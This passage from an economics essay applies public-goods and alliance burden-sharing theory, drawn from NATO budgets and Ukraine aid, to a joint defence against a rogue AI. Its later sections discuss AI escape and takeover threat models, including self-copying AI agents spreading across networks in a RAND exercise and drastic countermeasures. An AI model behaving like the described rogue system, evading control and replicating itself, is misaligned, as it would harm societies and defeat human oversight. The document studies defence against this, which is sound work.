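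The allies' estimated defence spending for 2026 ranges from 1.61% to 5.33% of GDP, so fear has not evened out their burdens. Olson and Zeckhauser expected that it would when insecurity makes defence a superior good, but they assumed that the whole alliance would be frightened, and Spain clearly isn't as frightened as Lithuania.

The rise also doesn't show that free-riding has stopped. The yearly cuts that Kuokštytė and Kuokštis estimated would be too small to notice in a country whose spending grew by 20% or 50% because of Russia. Lithuania could be relying partly on Germany's new forces and still have the highest burden in NATO.

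Future budgets may help distinguish between the explanations. If the danger from Russia recedes while American troops stay, frontline allies' defence burdens should fall towards those of other small members. If the Americans withdraw troops after Hegseth's review and the threat from Russia has not grown, a further rise in Baltic budgets would be better evidence that American protection had kept them lower.

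## Can cost-sharing rules prevent free-riding?

Lithuania has one of the heaviest defence burdens in NATO, but it still pays the full cost of each battalion it adds and shares the protection with 31 other countries. American pressure and fear of Russia can raise budgets without changing that arrangement. Under marginal cost sharing, allies split the cost of each extra unit, so a country that pays 10% compares its own benefit with only that share.

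### What a 10% share does

Suppose an alliance is deciding how long to make a fuel pipeline that costs €1 million per kilometre. The first kilometre is worth €4 million to the members combined, and each further kilometre is worth €10,000 less than the one before. The best length is 300 km, because the next kilometre would be worth exactly what it costs.

A member that gets a tenth of the benefit values the first kilometre at €400,000, so it would build nothing if it had to pay the full €1 million per kilometre itself. If it pays only 10% of the cost, or €100,000 per kilometre, it wants to keep building until one more kilometre is worth only €100,000 to it, which happens at 300 km. Every other member whose share of the cost equals its share of the benefit wants the same length.

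If the negotiators give this country a 15% share instead, it wants a 250 km pipeline, and with a 5% share it wants 350 km. NATO decides by consensus, so the member that wants the shortest pipeline can block a longer one.

The alliance could try to set the right percentages by asking each country what the pipeline is worth to it, but governments would then have a reason to understate the value. If everyone is honest, the country pays €30 million for benefits worth €75 million. If it alone reports half of its true benefit, its share falls to about 5.3% and the alliance builds 295 km. The country loses about €0.5 million in benefits and saves about €14.5 million. If all the members halve their reports, the percentages are the same as under honest reporting, but the alliance builds only 200 km and every member is worse off.

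A formula based on national income removes most of this temptation, because a country's share no longer depends on what it says about the pipeline. But the shares match the benefits only by chance, and a government can still exaggerate its reluctance in the hope that the others will offer concessions.

### The infrastructure test

Olson and Zeckhauser looked for the effect of cost sharing in NATO's spending on common supply depots, pipelines and similar installations, which the allies already paid for by negotiated percentages. The table, calculated from their figures for 1960, compares six members' shares of the fourteen countries' totals.

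| Ally | Share of national income | Share of military spending | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.0% | 74.2% | 37.0% |
| United Kingdom | 8.8% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| West Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Portugal | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The United States paid a share of infrastructure costs half as large as its share of military spending, while Norway's infrastructure share was about seven times its military share. Across all fourteen members, those with larger national incomes tended to spend a smaller percentage of them on infrastructure (rank correlation −0.538), the reverse of the pattern for military forces. Larger members also tended to have larger military budgets relative to their infrastructure shares (correlation 0.582). Both correlations are significant at the 5% level.

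The same governments paid generously for one kind of defence and sparingly for another, which counts against the idea that small allies were simply irresponsible. The contrast also helps explain a finding that seemed to contradict the theory. In 1963 the economists Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport concluded that the United States was not paying a disproportionate share of the cost of international cooperation. Olson and Zeckhauser replied that the organisations Kravis and Davenport had examined, such as the Universal Postal Union, usually split costs by percentage too.

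But cost sharing may not fully explain the infrastructure result. It removes the tendency for large members to overpay, but gives small ones no reason to overpay. Olson and Zeckhauser pointed out that all the installations were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host country. Building them also brought in foreign currency, and because the sums were small, a minor ally could gain prestige cheaply by offering to pay a larger percentage.

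To check how much hosting might matter, we can leave out the United States, Britain and Canada, which lay outside continental Europe. The correlation among the other eleven members is −0.28, far from significant. If we also leave out Portugal, which was small but had a low percentage, it is −0.62. Hosting may therefore explain much of the result, but probably not all of it. The test also measures only how the allies divided the bill, not whether they built the right amount of infrastructure.

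### Common funding today

NATO's common funding came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, according to CSIS. Members' shares are based on national income but are far from proportional to it. The United States pays about 14.9%, although it had 52% of the allies' combined GDP and accounted for 60% of their military spending in 2025, as Airforce Technology (2026) reports. In 2019 the allies agreed to cut the American share from 22.1% to 16.35%, the same as Germany's.

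In July 2026 NATO raised the fund's ceiling to €6.5 billion for 2027 and approved a €27 billion programme to modernise its fuel storage and distribution, with new pipelines in the east and south-east. The fund is still tiny compared with members' national military budgets, which NATO puts at over $1.4 trillion for 2025.

In June 2026 Hegseth said that American payments into the fund would fall if other allies were slow to raise their own spending, according to PBS's *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies*. If the United States stopped paying and the others covered the gap in proportion to their current shares, each would pay about 17.5% more. For a country with a 10% share of the 2025 budget, that is roughly an extra €80 million a year.

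The allies could afford this, but the threat weakens the incentive that cost sharing creates. A government approves a project because it expects to pay only its own percentage. If the country in the pipeline example expected a member with a 14.9% share to drop out, it would expect its own share to rise from 10% to almost 12%, and it would want to stop at about 282 km instead of 300.

The allies have never paid for their main forces this way, possibly because the change would need the consent of governments that stood to lose money. In 2025 the United States spent $838 billion on defence and the other allies spent $574 billion. If they divided the total by the common-funding formula, the American bill would fall to about $210 billion and the other allies' combined bill would more than double. If they divided it by GDP, the other allies would pay about 18% more.

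National forces also serve purposes that other allies don't share. Under a common formula, Turkey would have to help pay for the Greek forces that face it. European taxpayers would help pay for American ships in the Pacific, and their governments would presumably want a say in where those ships went. A pipeline is easier to share because the members can agree on its purpose and none of them can deploy it to a war that the others oppose.

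### Who pays for Ukraine's American weapons?

Since 2025 many NATO allies have pooled money to buy American weapons for Ukraine through the Prioritised Ukraine Requirements List (PURL). The scheme replaced direct American aid, which the Trump administration had wound down. Ukraine is not a NATO member, but countries that fear Russia benefit from Ukraine's defence whether or not they help to pay for it.

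Trump and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, agreed on the Prioritized Ukraine Requirements List (PURL) in July 2025. Ukraine asks for weapons, and NATO's top commander in Europe approves the list. Countries contribute voluntarily (European Security & Defence, *PURL funding starts to flow*, 2025). Their money funds packages worth about $500 million each, which the United States delivers. PURL pools money without sharing marginal costs, because a country that gives another $100 million pays all of it.

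In PURL's first year, 29 countries gave $6.7 billion, more than NATO's whole common budget for 2025, according to *A year of PURL* (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, 2026). The five largest contributors paid about 72% of the $6.7 billion.

| Contributor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Norway | $1,360 million |
| Netherlands | $1,163 million |
| Germany | $900 million |
| Canada | $834 million |
| Sweden | $546 million |
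| The other 24 countries together | About $1,900 million |

A few countries carried most of the cost, as the theory predicts, but they were not the largest. Germany's economy is about ten times the size of Norway's, yet Germany gave a third less. Norway borders Russia and so has more at stake, but that doesn't explain why the Netherlands and Canada gave so much.

Shortly before the Ankara summit, France, Italy, Turkey, Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia had given nothing to PURL. Atlantic Council's *More European NATO allies should step up help to Ukraine through PURL* (2026) reports that France preferred to build up European arms production, Italy cited ceasefire talks, and Turkey wanted to remain a mediator. The article finds these reasons weak, but it also counts France and Italy among Ukraine's largest supporters by other means. At a donors' meeting in November 2026, for instance, France promised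 two fighter aircraft and a radar, while Germany and Norway each pledged another $300 million to PURL and Portugal pledged €50 million, according to h.ua's *На 37-му «Рамштайні» оголосили нові пакети військової допомоги Україні* (2026). A country that gives nothing to one fund may therefore be doing its part elsewhere.

Rutte tried to replace voluntary giving with a rule. In late April 2026 he suggested to the allies' ambassadors that each member give 0.25% of its GDP in aid to Ukraine (UNITED24 Media, *NATO Chief Pushes GDP-Based Ukraine Aid Formula at 0.25% Level*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain, Italy and Canada blocked it, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Five major NATO powers block NATO plan for additional military aid* (2026). At least seven allies, all already giving more than 0.25%, supported it. Rutte gave up before the summit, saying "I don't think this one will be proposed" (Yeni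 Şafak, *UK, France, Italy, Spain, Canada block NATO proposal*).

The five opponents have the largest economies in NATO after the United States and Germany, so in this case the small allies were asking the large ones to pay more. Some of the opposition may have been about what counts as aid, because several governments wanted credit for their part in a €90 billion European loan to Ukraine. But the plan's failure also shows why such rules are hard to adopt. The formula would have cost its supporters nothing, and the countries it would have bound could veto it.

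### Other remedies

A government can tax its citizens to pay for a public good, but no authority can tax NATO's members. Fifty years after the original theory, Zeckhauser co-wrote *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World* (Chen and Zeckhauser, 2016), which argues that without such an authority, countries have to rely on voluntary arrangements and should expect significant under-provision.

Under Schelling's fixed shares, members would keep their own armies, but an ally that raised its budget would oblige the others to raise theirs in proportion. Under the Hague pledge, an ally that goes above 3.5% of GDP doesn't oblige anyone else to spend more, so it bears the full cost of the increase. Schelling's version would give members a much stronger incentive to spend, but they would still have to agree on the total, and someone would have to enforce it.

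A matching grant works in much the same way. If a large ally adds one euro for every euro that a small ally spends on extra forces, the small ally pays half the cost, just as it would with a 50% share. But it is difficult to decide which spending is extra. A government that was going to buy €100 million of air defence anyway can claim the match, and the large ally pays €100 million without getting that government to spend any more. The large ally might also cut its ordinary budget to pay for the grants.

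A union of small members avoids these problems only if it can make its own members pay. The European Union does this to a limited extent. An EU loan provided $3.5 billion of the more than $10 billion that went to PURL and American arms sales to Ukraine in the year to September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO allies pour $10b into Ukraine aid* (2026). But EU members still set their own defence budgets, and George and Sandler found that they free-ride on one another. Smaller groups can pool money without a union, but only for as long as their members want to pay. The Nordic and Baltic countries, for example, paid for a PURL package together, according to Ruitenberg's *Nordic and Baltic countries team up to fund US arms for Ukraine* (2025).

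An alliance can also offer contributors something that others don't get, such as a base, a command post or a contract for local firms. Hosting facilities seems to have made small allies more willing to pay for infrastructure in 1960. These rewards cost money, though, and can distort what the alliance buys, for example if it puts a depot where it will win a government's consent rather than where the army needs it.

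A more elaborate solution, from bargaining theory, is for a neutral agency to propose a package of forces and payments. *Designing institutions for global security* (Gupta, 2012) gives an example of five allies facing a hostile state. One is eager to act, another is almost as eager, and three are reluctant because strong action would harm them. Left to itself, the most eager ally makes 4 units of effort, while the best total for the group is 1.9, so the problem is too much effort rather than the usual too little.

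Each reluctant ally would pay up to 10.29 for the reduction. The most eager ally needs 4.41 to accept it, and the second needs 1.21 not to add forces. The agency therefore has to collect only 5.62 from three countries that would pay almost 31 between them. The three payers and the most eager ally must all vote for the deal. The second ally gets no vote, because it does best if the deal fails and it can keep free-riding.

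The scheme works in theory because the agency knows exactly what each government wants and makes a single offer that nobody can renegotiate. Real governments would have the same reason to misstate their interests as in the pipeline example, and an ally left out of the vote could object to the whole procedure. Compensating the losers is still a useful idea. Rutte's plan asked Italy and Spain to give more to Ukraine but, as reported, offered them nothing in return. By Gupta's logic, Poland and Norway should have offered to pay Italy and Spain for their consent.

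## Is defence against a rogue AI the kind of good the theory describes?

Olson and Zeckhauser's model adds up all the members' forces. That works for two divisions on the same front, but not for a dyke, because a gap in one section lets the water through however strong the other sections are.

A defence against a rogue AI might have gaps of this kind, because a system that can copy itself between computers could survive in whichever country guards its machines worst. Alternatively, one laboratory might find a reliable way to shut the system down and share it, and research elsewhere would then hardly matter. How much free-riding to expect depends on which description is closer to the truth.

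### Three types of shared good

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three rules that turn separate contributions into a common level of protection. If G is the level everyone enjoys and g₁, g₂ and so on are the members' contributions, the rules are:

- summation, as in Olson and Zeckhauser's model: G = g₁ + g₂ + …
- weakest-link: G = the smallest contribution
- best-shot: G = the largest contribution

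The weakest-link rule applies when each member is responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule applies when any member's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize for the whole group, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine.

Suppose three states have incomes of 100, 50 and 10, and each would spend 4% of its income on defence if it stood alone. The table shows what they spend together, using the earlier formula with a weight of 0.04.

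| Type of good | State with 100 pays | State with 50 pays | State with 10 pays | Protection for all | Best level for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Best-shot | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Weakest-link | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.13 |
| Weakest-link, with a subsidy to the poorest | 3.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2.13 |

The other states buy nothing whether the good is summation or best-shot. With a summation good, the richest state's 4 units are already more than the others would have bought for themselves. With a best-shot good, the others would have to outspend the richest state to improve anybody's protection.

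The best-shot case has a second stable outcome, though. If the middle state has already committed to paying for 2 units, the richest state can raise the level of protection only by paying for more than 2 units itself, and its first two would duplicate what exists. By the formula, it prefers to pay nothing if it can get more than about 1.5 units free. A smaller state that acts first can therefore end up paying for everyone.

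With a weakest-link good, the two richer states stop at 0.4 because anything beyond the poorest state's contribution is wasted. The defence burdens are then 0.4% for the richest, 0.8% for the middle state and 4% for the poorest, the reverse of what the exploitation hypothesis predicts. The states could also get stuck at a lower level, such as 0.2 each, because no state gains by contributing more than the other two.

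No state is free-riding when protection is at 0.4. The poorest state spends what it would spend alone, and the others would spend more if that raised protection. The richest state can raise protection by paying to strengthen the poorest state's link. Protection then rises to 2, the level at which the middle state stops, and the richest state's spending rises by 3.2. It would have paid up to about 6.5 for this improvement, so the subsidy leaves it better off.

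States can free-ride again when it comes to paying for the subsidy, since the middle state also benefits from it and would rather let the richest state pay. The poorest state may also cut its own spending to nothing unless the help comes with conditions.

Hirshleifer showed that under-provision tends to be much milder with weakest-link goods than with summation goods, and worse with best-shot goods. In this example, the states reach less than a fifth of the best level even with a weakest-link good, because their incomes are unequal. If the same total income were divided equally, each state would contribute 2.13, which is the best level.

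The example also assumes that a given level of protection costs the same in every state. But a country with ten times as many computers may need ten times as many engineers to secure them. If the cost rises in proportion to income, all three states spend 4% of their incomes and reach the best level without any subsidy. Real costs probably fall between these two cases, because even a small country needs some specialists and a centre to coordinate them. The weakest-link rule alone therefore doesn't show that the poorest state would bear a heavy burden, and each task would need to be checked separately.

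Laboratory evidence supports the ranking of the three types. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in sequence and strongly confirmed that free-riding is least common with a weakest-link good and most common with a best-shot good. Governments face larger stakes and often can't see what others have contributed, conditions that are harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

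### Which type was NATO?

Economists have used the same distinction to study alliances. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, added the best-shot and weakest-link rules to the joint product model and devised a test to choose between them. They applied it to the two European blocs of 1880–1914, the Warsaw Pact from 1963 to 1987 and NATO from 1961 to 1987.

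*The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods* (Dutheil de la Rochère, Josselin and Rocaboy, 2011) studied NATO from 1955 to 2006. It found that NATO behaved like a best-shot alliance until 1970 and like a summation alliance afterwards. The shift roughly fits NATO's adoption of flexible response in 1967, which made each ally's conventional forces matter more.

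The date is less certain, since the other evidence points to anywhere from 1961 to 1975. The two types are also hard to tell apart because both can produce the same budgets, such as the 4, 0 and 0 in the worked example. To distinguish them, a researcher has to look at how allies respond when one of them changes its spending, but the common threat makes those responses hard to interpret.

### Is AI safety a public good?

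*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory of public goods to AI. Its 16 co-authors come from universities and research institutes in several countries, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. They argue that companies and governments may free-ride on one another's spending on safety. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers.

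They also use Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that have enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever the others do. The richest state in the summation example is one. A great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect other countries too. But they warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers can also speed up a race to build more powerful AI, which would cancel some of the benefit. In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, which leaves out this risk, an ally's extra spending never makes the others less safe.

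Blomquist and colleagues focus mainly on developing AI safely. Defence against a system that is already out of control involves different work. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run four times at RAND to see what governments might need. Each time, different participants played senior members of the American National Security Council. They first learned of a massive cyberattack that nobody could trace. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through computer networks worldwide and undermining economies and armies, with no known motive.

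The players wanted ways to identify the attacker and analyse AI systems quickly, infrastructure that would survive the attack, and a plan prepared in advance. Many thought existing capabilities would be insufficient. Their views are evidence of what informed Americans believed they lacked in an invented crisis, but they don't establish which measures would work.

The next table divides a joint defence into six tasks. Its answers are inferences from Hirshleifer's definitions and from how each task would work in practice.

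| Task | Who benefits? | Can others be excluded? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on detecting and stopping the system | Any state that gets the results | Yes, through secrecy | Best-shot |
| Shared warning | Any state that receives it | Yes, through secrecy | Best-shot, but summation when the evidence is scattered |
| Control of computing power | Every threatened state | No | Weakest-link among states with many advanced chips |
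| Hardening of networks | Mainly their owners, partly others | Mostly | Largely private, with a weakest-link part |
| Keeping essential services running | Mainly the state's own residents | Mostly | Largely private |
| Armed force | Every threatened state | No | Best-shot if one strike is enough, otherwise weakest-link |

### Research and warning

A method for detecting a rogue AI's hidden copies would work in Portugal as well as in the United States. Once one team has a method that works, a weaker method from a second team adds little. Research is therefore close to a best-shot good, the type with the most free-riding.

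Until someone finds a method, each extra team raises the chance of finding one, though by less than the team before. If each team has an independent 30% chance, two teams have a 51% chance between them and three have about 66%. A country with a small research budget could therefore still help, particularly if it tried an approach that the large laboratories had neglected.

Research also differs from NATO's deterrence because its owner can keep it from others. Economists call something a club good if people can share it without using it up but its owner can exclude those who don't pay. Blomquist and colleagues give satellite networks as an example. A state that discovered how to stop a rogue AI could offer the method only to countries that had helped pay for the research, which would reduce free-riding.

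That condition might be hard to keep in an emergency. A rogue AI that survived in a country without the method could spread back to countries that had it, so the owner would have a strong interest in giving the method away. Olson and Zeckhauser made the same point about a large ally that threatens to leave a small one undefended.

The better reason for secrecy is that safety research can itself be dangerous. Some safety measures require advanced AI or help to advance it, which Blomquist and colleagues call safety-capability entanglement. A state that shares a tool for finding weaknesses in computer networks may also be sharing a tool for attacking them. Governments might then withhold useful work even from countries willing to pay for it.

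A warning is easy to pass on, so one state that notices the system early can alert all the others. But noticing the system may take reports from many places. Fifty similar failures at power stations in twelve countries suggest a common cause in a way that one strange failure in Denmark does not. Each state's reports then add to the total, as in the summation case, and each state may hope that the others will do the reporting.

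Private companies hold much of the evidence. The RAND players noted that the American government could see little of the AI's behaviour and would depend on the owners and operators of the affected networks, and that most experts on AI work for private companies. A government that promises its allies a prompt warning may be unable to keep that promise if a telecommunications firm hides a break-in from its customers.

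States must also believe the warning. In the exercise, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If the United States announced that a damaging attack had come from an AI acting alone, other governments might suspect Washington of protecting itself or an American company. A state needs its own analysts to check such a claim, so it can't rely entirely on the best-informed ally, even if that ally shares everything it knows.

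### Control of computing power

AI systems run on computers, and the most capable systems need many advanced chips. States could deny a rogue AI these computers by tracking where the chips go, stopping smugglers and requiring data centres to check what they are running. Every threatened country would benefit, including those that did nothing.

Inspecting data centres is the task most like maintaining a dyke, which protects only as well as its lowest section. If thirty countries inspect their data centres and one large country doesn't, a rogue AI can run in that country. Further effort by the thirty would achieve little, however much they valued the protection.

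However, the danger from a gap in one country's defences depends on how many chips it leaves unguarded. Suppose a rogue AI needs 10,000 advanced chips to remain dangerous. One country with 500 unguarded chips can't give it a refuge, but twenty such countries can if the system can use their machines together. The weakest-link rule therefore describes states with many chips better than states with few, such as Luxembourg. Countries where the chipmakers operate could also do some of the guarding for everyone, by recording who buys each chip or building in a way to check its location.

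In the worked example, the weakest state is weak because it is poor, so a subsidy helps. But a state might instead choose to leave its data centres unchecked because lax rules attract customers. Paying it to improve would reward it for being lax, and other states might relax their own rules in the hope of being paid too.

### Networks and essential services

Hardening a network means making it harder to break into, for example by replacing old software and limiting what each user can access. Most of the benefit goes to the network's owner. A Belgian hospital that secures its patient records protects them whether or not a Greek hospital does the same, and it can't rely on the Greek hospital's security instead of its own.

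Securing a network also benefits others, because attackers use one network to reach the next. If a small supplier has a trusted connection to a large bank, someone who breaks into the supplier may get into the bank. The weakest-link rule fits that pair better than it fits the world as a whole, since taking control of a tax office in Luxembourg doesn't give an attacker access to Germany's power stations.

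Private benefits don't guarantee that owners will spend enough. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. In November 2026, the agency predicted in *Cyber chief* that AI-powered attacks would hit the country's critical infrastructure within two years. That August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies had called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and similar targets, according to an Axios report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies said organisations had only months to prepare. Some of the signatories sell security services or the AI that attackers might use, so they aren't neutral, but the NCSC gave a similar warning.

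A state has reason to harden its networks even if it thinks a rogue AI unlikely. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stopping a hostile AI at the point where it tries to do harm would work whoever was behind it. The same defences would protect against a criminal, a hostile government or a company that tried to seize power. The post acknowledges that this would be difficult against a very capable system. The benefits are more certain against weaker attackers, which gives governments a private reason to pay for these defences.

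Keeping essential services such as water, electricity and medical care running after a successful attack is an even more private good. The RAND players asked for secure communications and backup systems because they thought the existing ones could be fatally compromised. A generator in a Danish hospital does nothing for patients in Spain, so Spain cannot free-ride on it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, partly by making the systems it depends on more resilient. A country can follow that advice without an international agreement. Some services do cross borders, and a country that shares an electricity grid with its neighbour may lose power when its neighbour does. Even so, countries that invested too little in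 resilience would do so more because they were short-sighted or poor than because they relied on other states.

### Armed force and other drastic measures

A government might try to destroy the machines a rogue AI was running on. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options for an imminent catastrophe: a nuclear explosion high above the earth, whose electromagnetic pulse can disable electronics over a wide area; a worldwide internet shutdown; and a specialised AI tool released against the rogue system. Vermeer notes that a state could in principle carry out such measures quickly and alone.

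If one state could succeed alone, force would be a best-shot good. Other governments would have little reason to build the same capability unless they didn't trust that state to use it well.

Their distrust would be reasonable, because an electromagnetic pulse doesn't stop at a border and an internet shutdown would harm every country that depends on the network. The state that acted would weigh the damage to itself but might neglect the damage to others. It could then use too much force, as in Gupta's example of the eager ally, where the reluctant members would have paid for restraint.

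Force might also fail unless it reached every copy of the system. Each government would then have to shut down infected machines on its own territory, and a single refusal could undo the work of the others. The type of good would depend on how widely the system had spread. While it ran in one data centre, the host country could end the danger for everyone. A month later, ending it might require action in fifty countries.

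Hirshleifer argued that disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour because a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, which is close to the weakest-link rule. Governments facing a rogue AI in every country's networks might cooperate for the same reason, but each would first have to know that its own contribution was decisive. In the RAND exercise, the players began without knowing who was attacking them, and many doubted that an effective response would be possible once they knew.

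### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

A recent discovery in cryptography shows how one danger can involve several types of good at once. No rogue AI was involved. Researchers at the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

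The discovery was close to a best-shot good. Two companies did the work, and thousands of organisations that had spent nothing on it could learn that they needed to change their encryption.

The warning was partly a public good and partly a club good. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government first. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The public knows that the weaknesses exist, but not which algorithms they affect. The companies are withholding their methods and have restricted access to the findings.

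Secrecy here keeps information from attackers as well as from other defenders, but it probably won't work for ever. According to the joint statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Replacing the encryption is a separate task, which each organisation has to do for its own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI can't do it for a Polish railway. The owners have a private reason to act. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*), which they will be able to read if they later learn to break the old encryption.

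The weakest-link rule applies to each connection separately. Two computers can use the new encryption only if both support it, so a ministry that has upgraded can use it with every other ministry that has upgraded, but not with one that hasn't. One slow country therefore weakens only its own connections.

Large suppliers also make the task easier. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. People who use reputable services and devices that update automatically will get this protection without doing anything. A few companies can strengthen millions of links at once, which makes part of the work more like a best-shot good. Older equipment is harder to fix, and the NSA warned that organisations may never be able to secure some of the equipment they buy today.

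The owners are also moving at different speeds. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their change forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NSA has urged operators of American national security systems to move faster too, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that it wants them to be able to switch algorithms easily in future. Britain has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should change by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional".

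The two companies that found the weaknesses plan to change their encryption much earlier than the British timetable requires. This may be because their systems are newer and easier to change. But they also know exactly what is wrong, and an organisation that has heard only that some algorithms are weak has less reason to put the work ahead of its other expenses. If that knowledge explains the earlier date, keeping the details secret protects organisations that haven't changed their encryption yet but also slows them down.

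## What would states contribute to a joint defence against a rogue AI?

No state has yet had to fight a rogue AI, so there is no record of defence spending like the one Olson and Zeckhauser had for NATO. The closest public record is the budgets of the institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 to test advanced AI systems and study their dangers. These budgets pay for safety and preparedness, and they are only a loose proxy for what states would contribute in a crisis, since a state that spends little on preparedness may still contribute heavily in an emergency.

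### What governments spend now

The American budget in the table comes from NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US institute, and the British one from DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry. *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a plan by Japan's Cabinet Office to strengthen the Japanese institute, gives the Japanese budget and all three countries' staff numbers. The European staff number is from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

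| Government | Latest public budget | For every million of GDP | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $11.0 million (fiscal 2026) | $0.3 | About 30 (2024) |
| European Union | – | – | More than 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Japan | ¥8.8 billion (fiscal 2025, supplementary) | ¥13 | 31 |
| Britain | £60 million (2026/27) | £19 | About 200 (2025) |

The third column uses rounded GDP estimates of $32 trillion, ¥670 trillion and £3.1 trillion. All the shares are tiny. Britain's is about 0.002% of GDP, less than a thousandth of what it spends on its armed forces.

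The exploitation hypothesis predicts that the largest economy will give the largest share. Among these three countries the order is exactly the reverse, and Britain's share is more than fifty times America's. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

The launch budgets of two smaller economies also suggest that the size of an economy doesn't predict much, in either direction, about the share of GDP it commits. Canada's 2024 federal budget promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or about C$3 a year for every C$1 million of GDP. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre that the government founded in 2022 with S$50 million. Spread over five years, that would be about S$13 a year for every S$1 million of GDP, close to Japan's share.

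The figures could change quickly. The American government has asked Congress to raise its institute's budget to $28.0 million, which would still leave its share at about a twentieth of Britain's. Congress has yet to settle next year's science budgets, and its stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Britain has announced an extra £120 million for its institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that money lasts three years, the British figure will rise to about £32 per million.

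Japan's ¥8.8 billion is the least reliable figure in the table. It comes from a single supplementary budget, and the previous year's gave the institute only ¥380 million, or about ¥0.6 per ¥1 million of GDP. Some of the new money will pay an outside research body to study the safety of robots that work alongside people.

Budgets also miss contributions that cost a government little. For example, the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to document their systems, and "loss of control" is one of the risks it covers. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that officials can interview a company's staff, fine it or shut it out of the European market. The EU pays a few dozen salaries to enforce this, while the companies, many of them American or Chinese, bear most of the expense. That expense doesn't appear in government budgets, just as the main cost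 of conscription doesn't appear in a NATO member's defence budget. If an American company makes a model safer to satisfy EU regulators, people in Brazil may get the safer model too.

### Shared work and the US–China channel

An international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, including the United States and the EU, and Japan leads its work on joint testing. Much of what the members share is labour and data. For example, Japan's National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making AI output in Japanese safer, and the Japanese safety institute shared them with other countries. Japan had its own reasons to build the datasets, so they are a small example of a joint product.

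Britain pays for much of the rest. Its institute provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which any government can read for free. In July 2025 the British and Canadian institutes also announced a fund of about ¥3 billion (roughly £15 million), according to Japan's Cabinet Office, for research on keeping AI systems under human control. These contributions are voluntary, with no formula like the one that sets each government's percentage of NATO's common funding.

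The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have agreed to much less. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they promised to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' wording, which is nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports the same terms.

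The agreed wording commits each side to talk and to keep a line of communication open. It doesn't specify a sum of money, define an incident or require either government to report one. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty is also loosely worded, but it at least commits members to assist.

A hotline costs almost nothing to run, so free-riding on the running costs isn't a worry, but using it can hurt the country that calls. If an American company lost control of a system, a prompt call to Beijing would embarrass the United States and might reveal what its best models can do, while much of the benefit of the warning would go to China. Each government will therefore be tempted to call later than would be best for the two countries together, which is a form of under-provision.

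### While the danger seems remote

NATO's record suggests that total effort will stay low until governments feel threatened, and that one or two governments will supply most of it. Most allies still spent less than 2% of GDP on defence eight years after Russia seized Crimea.

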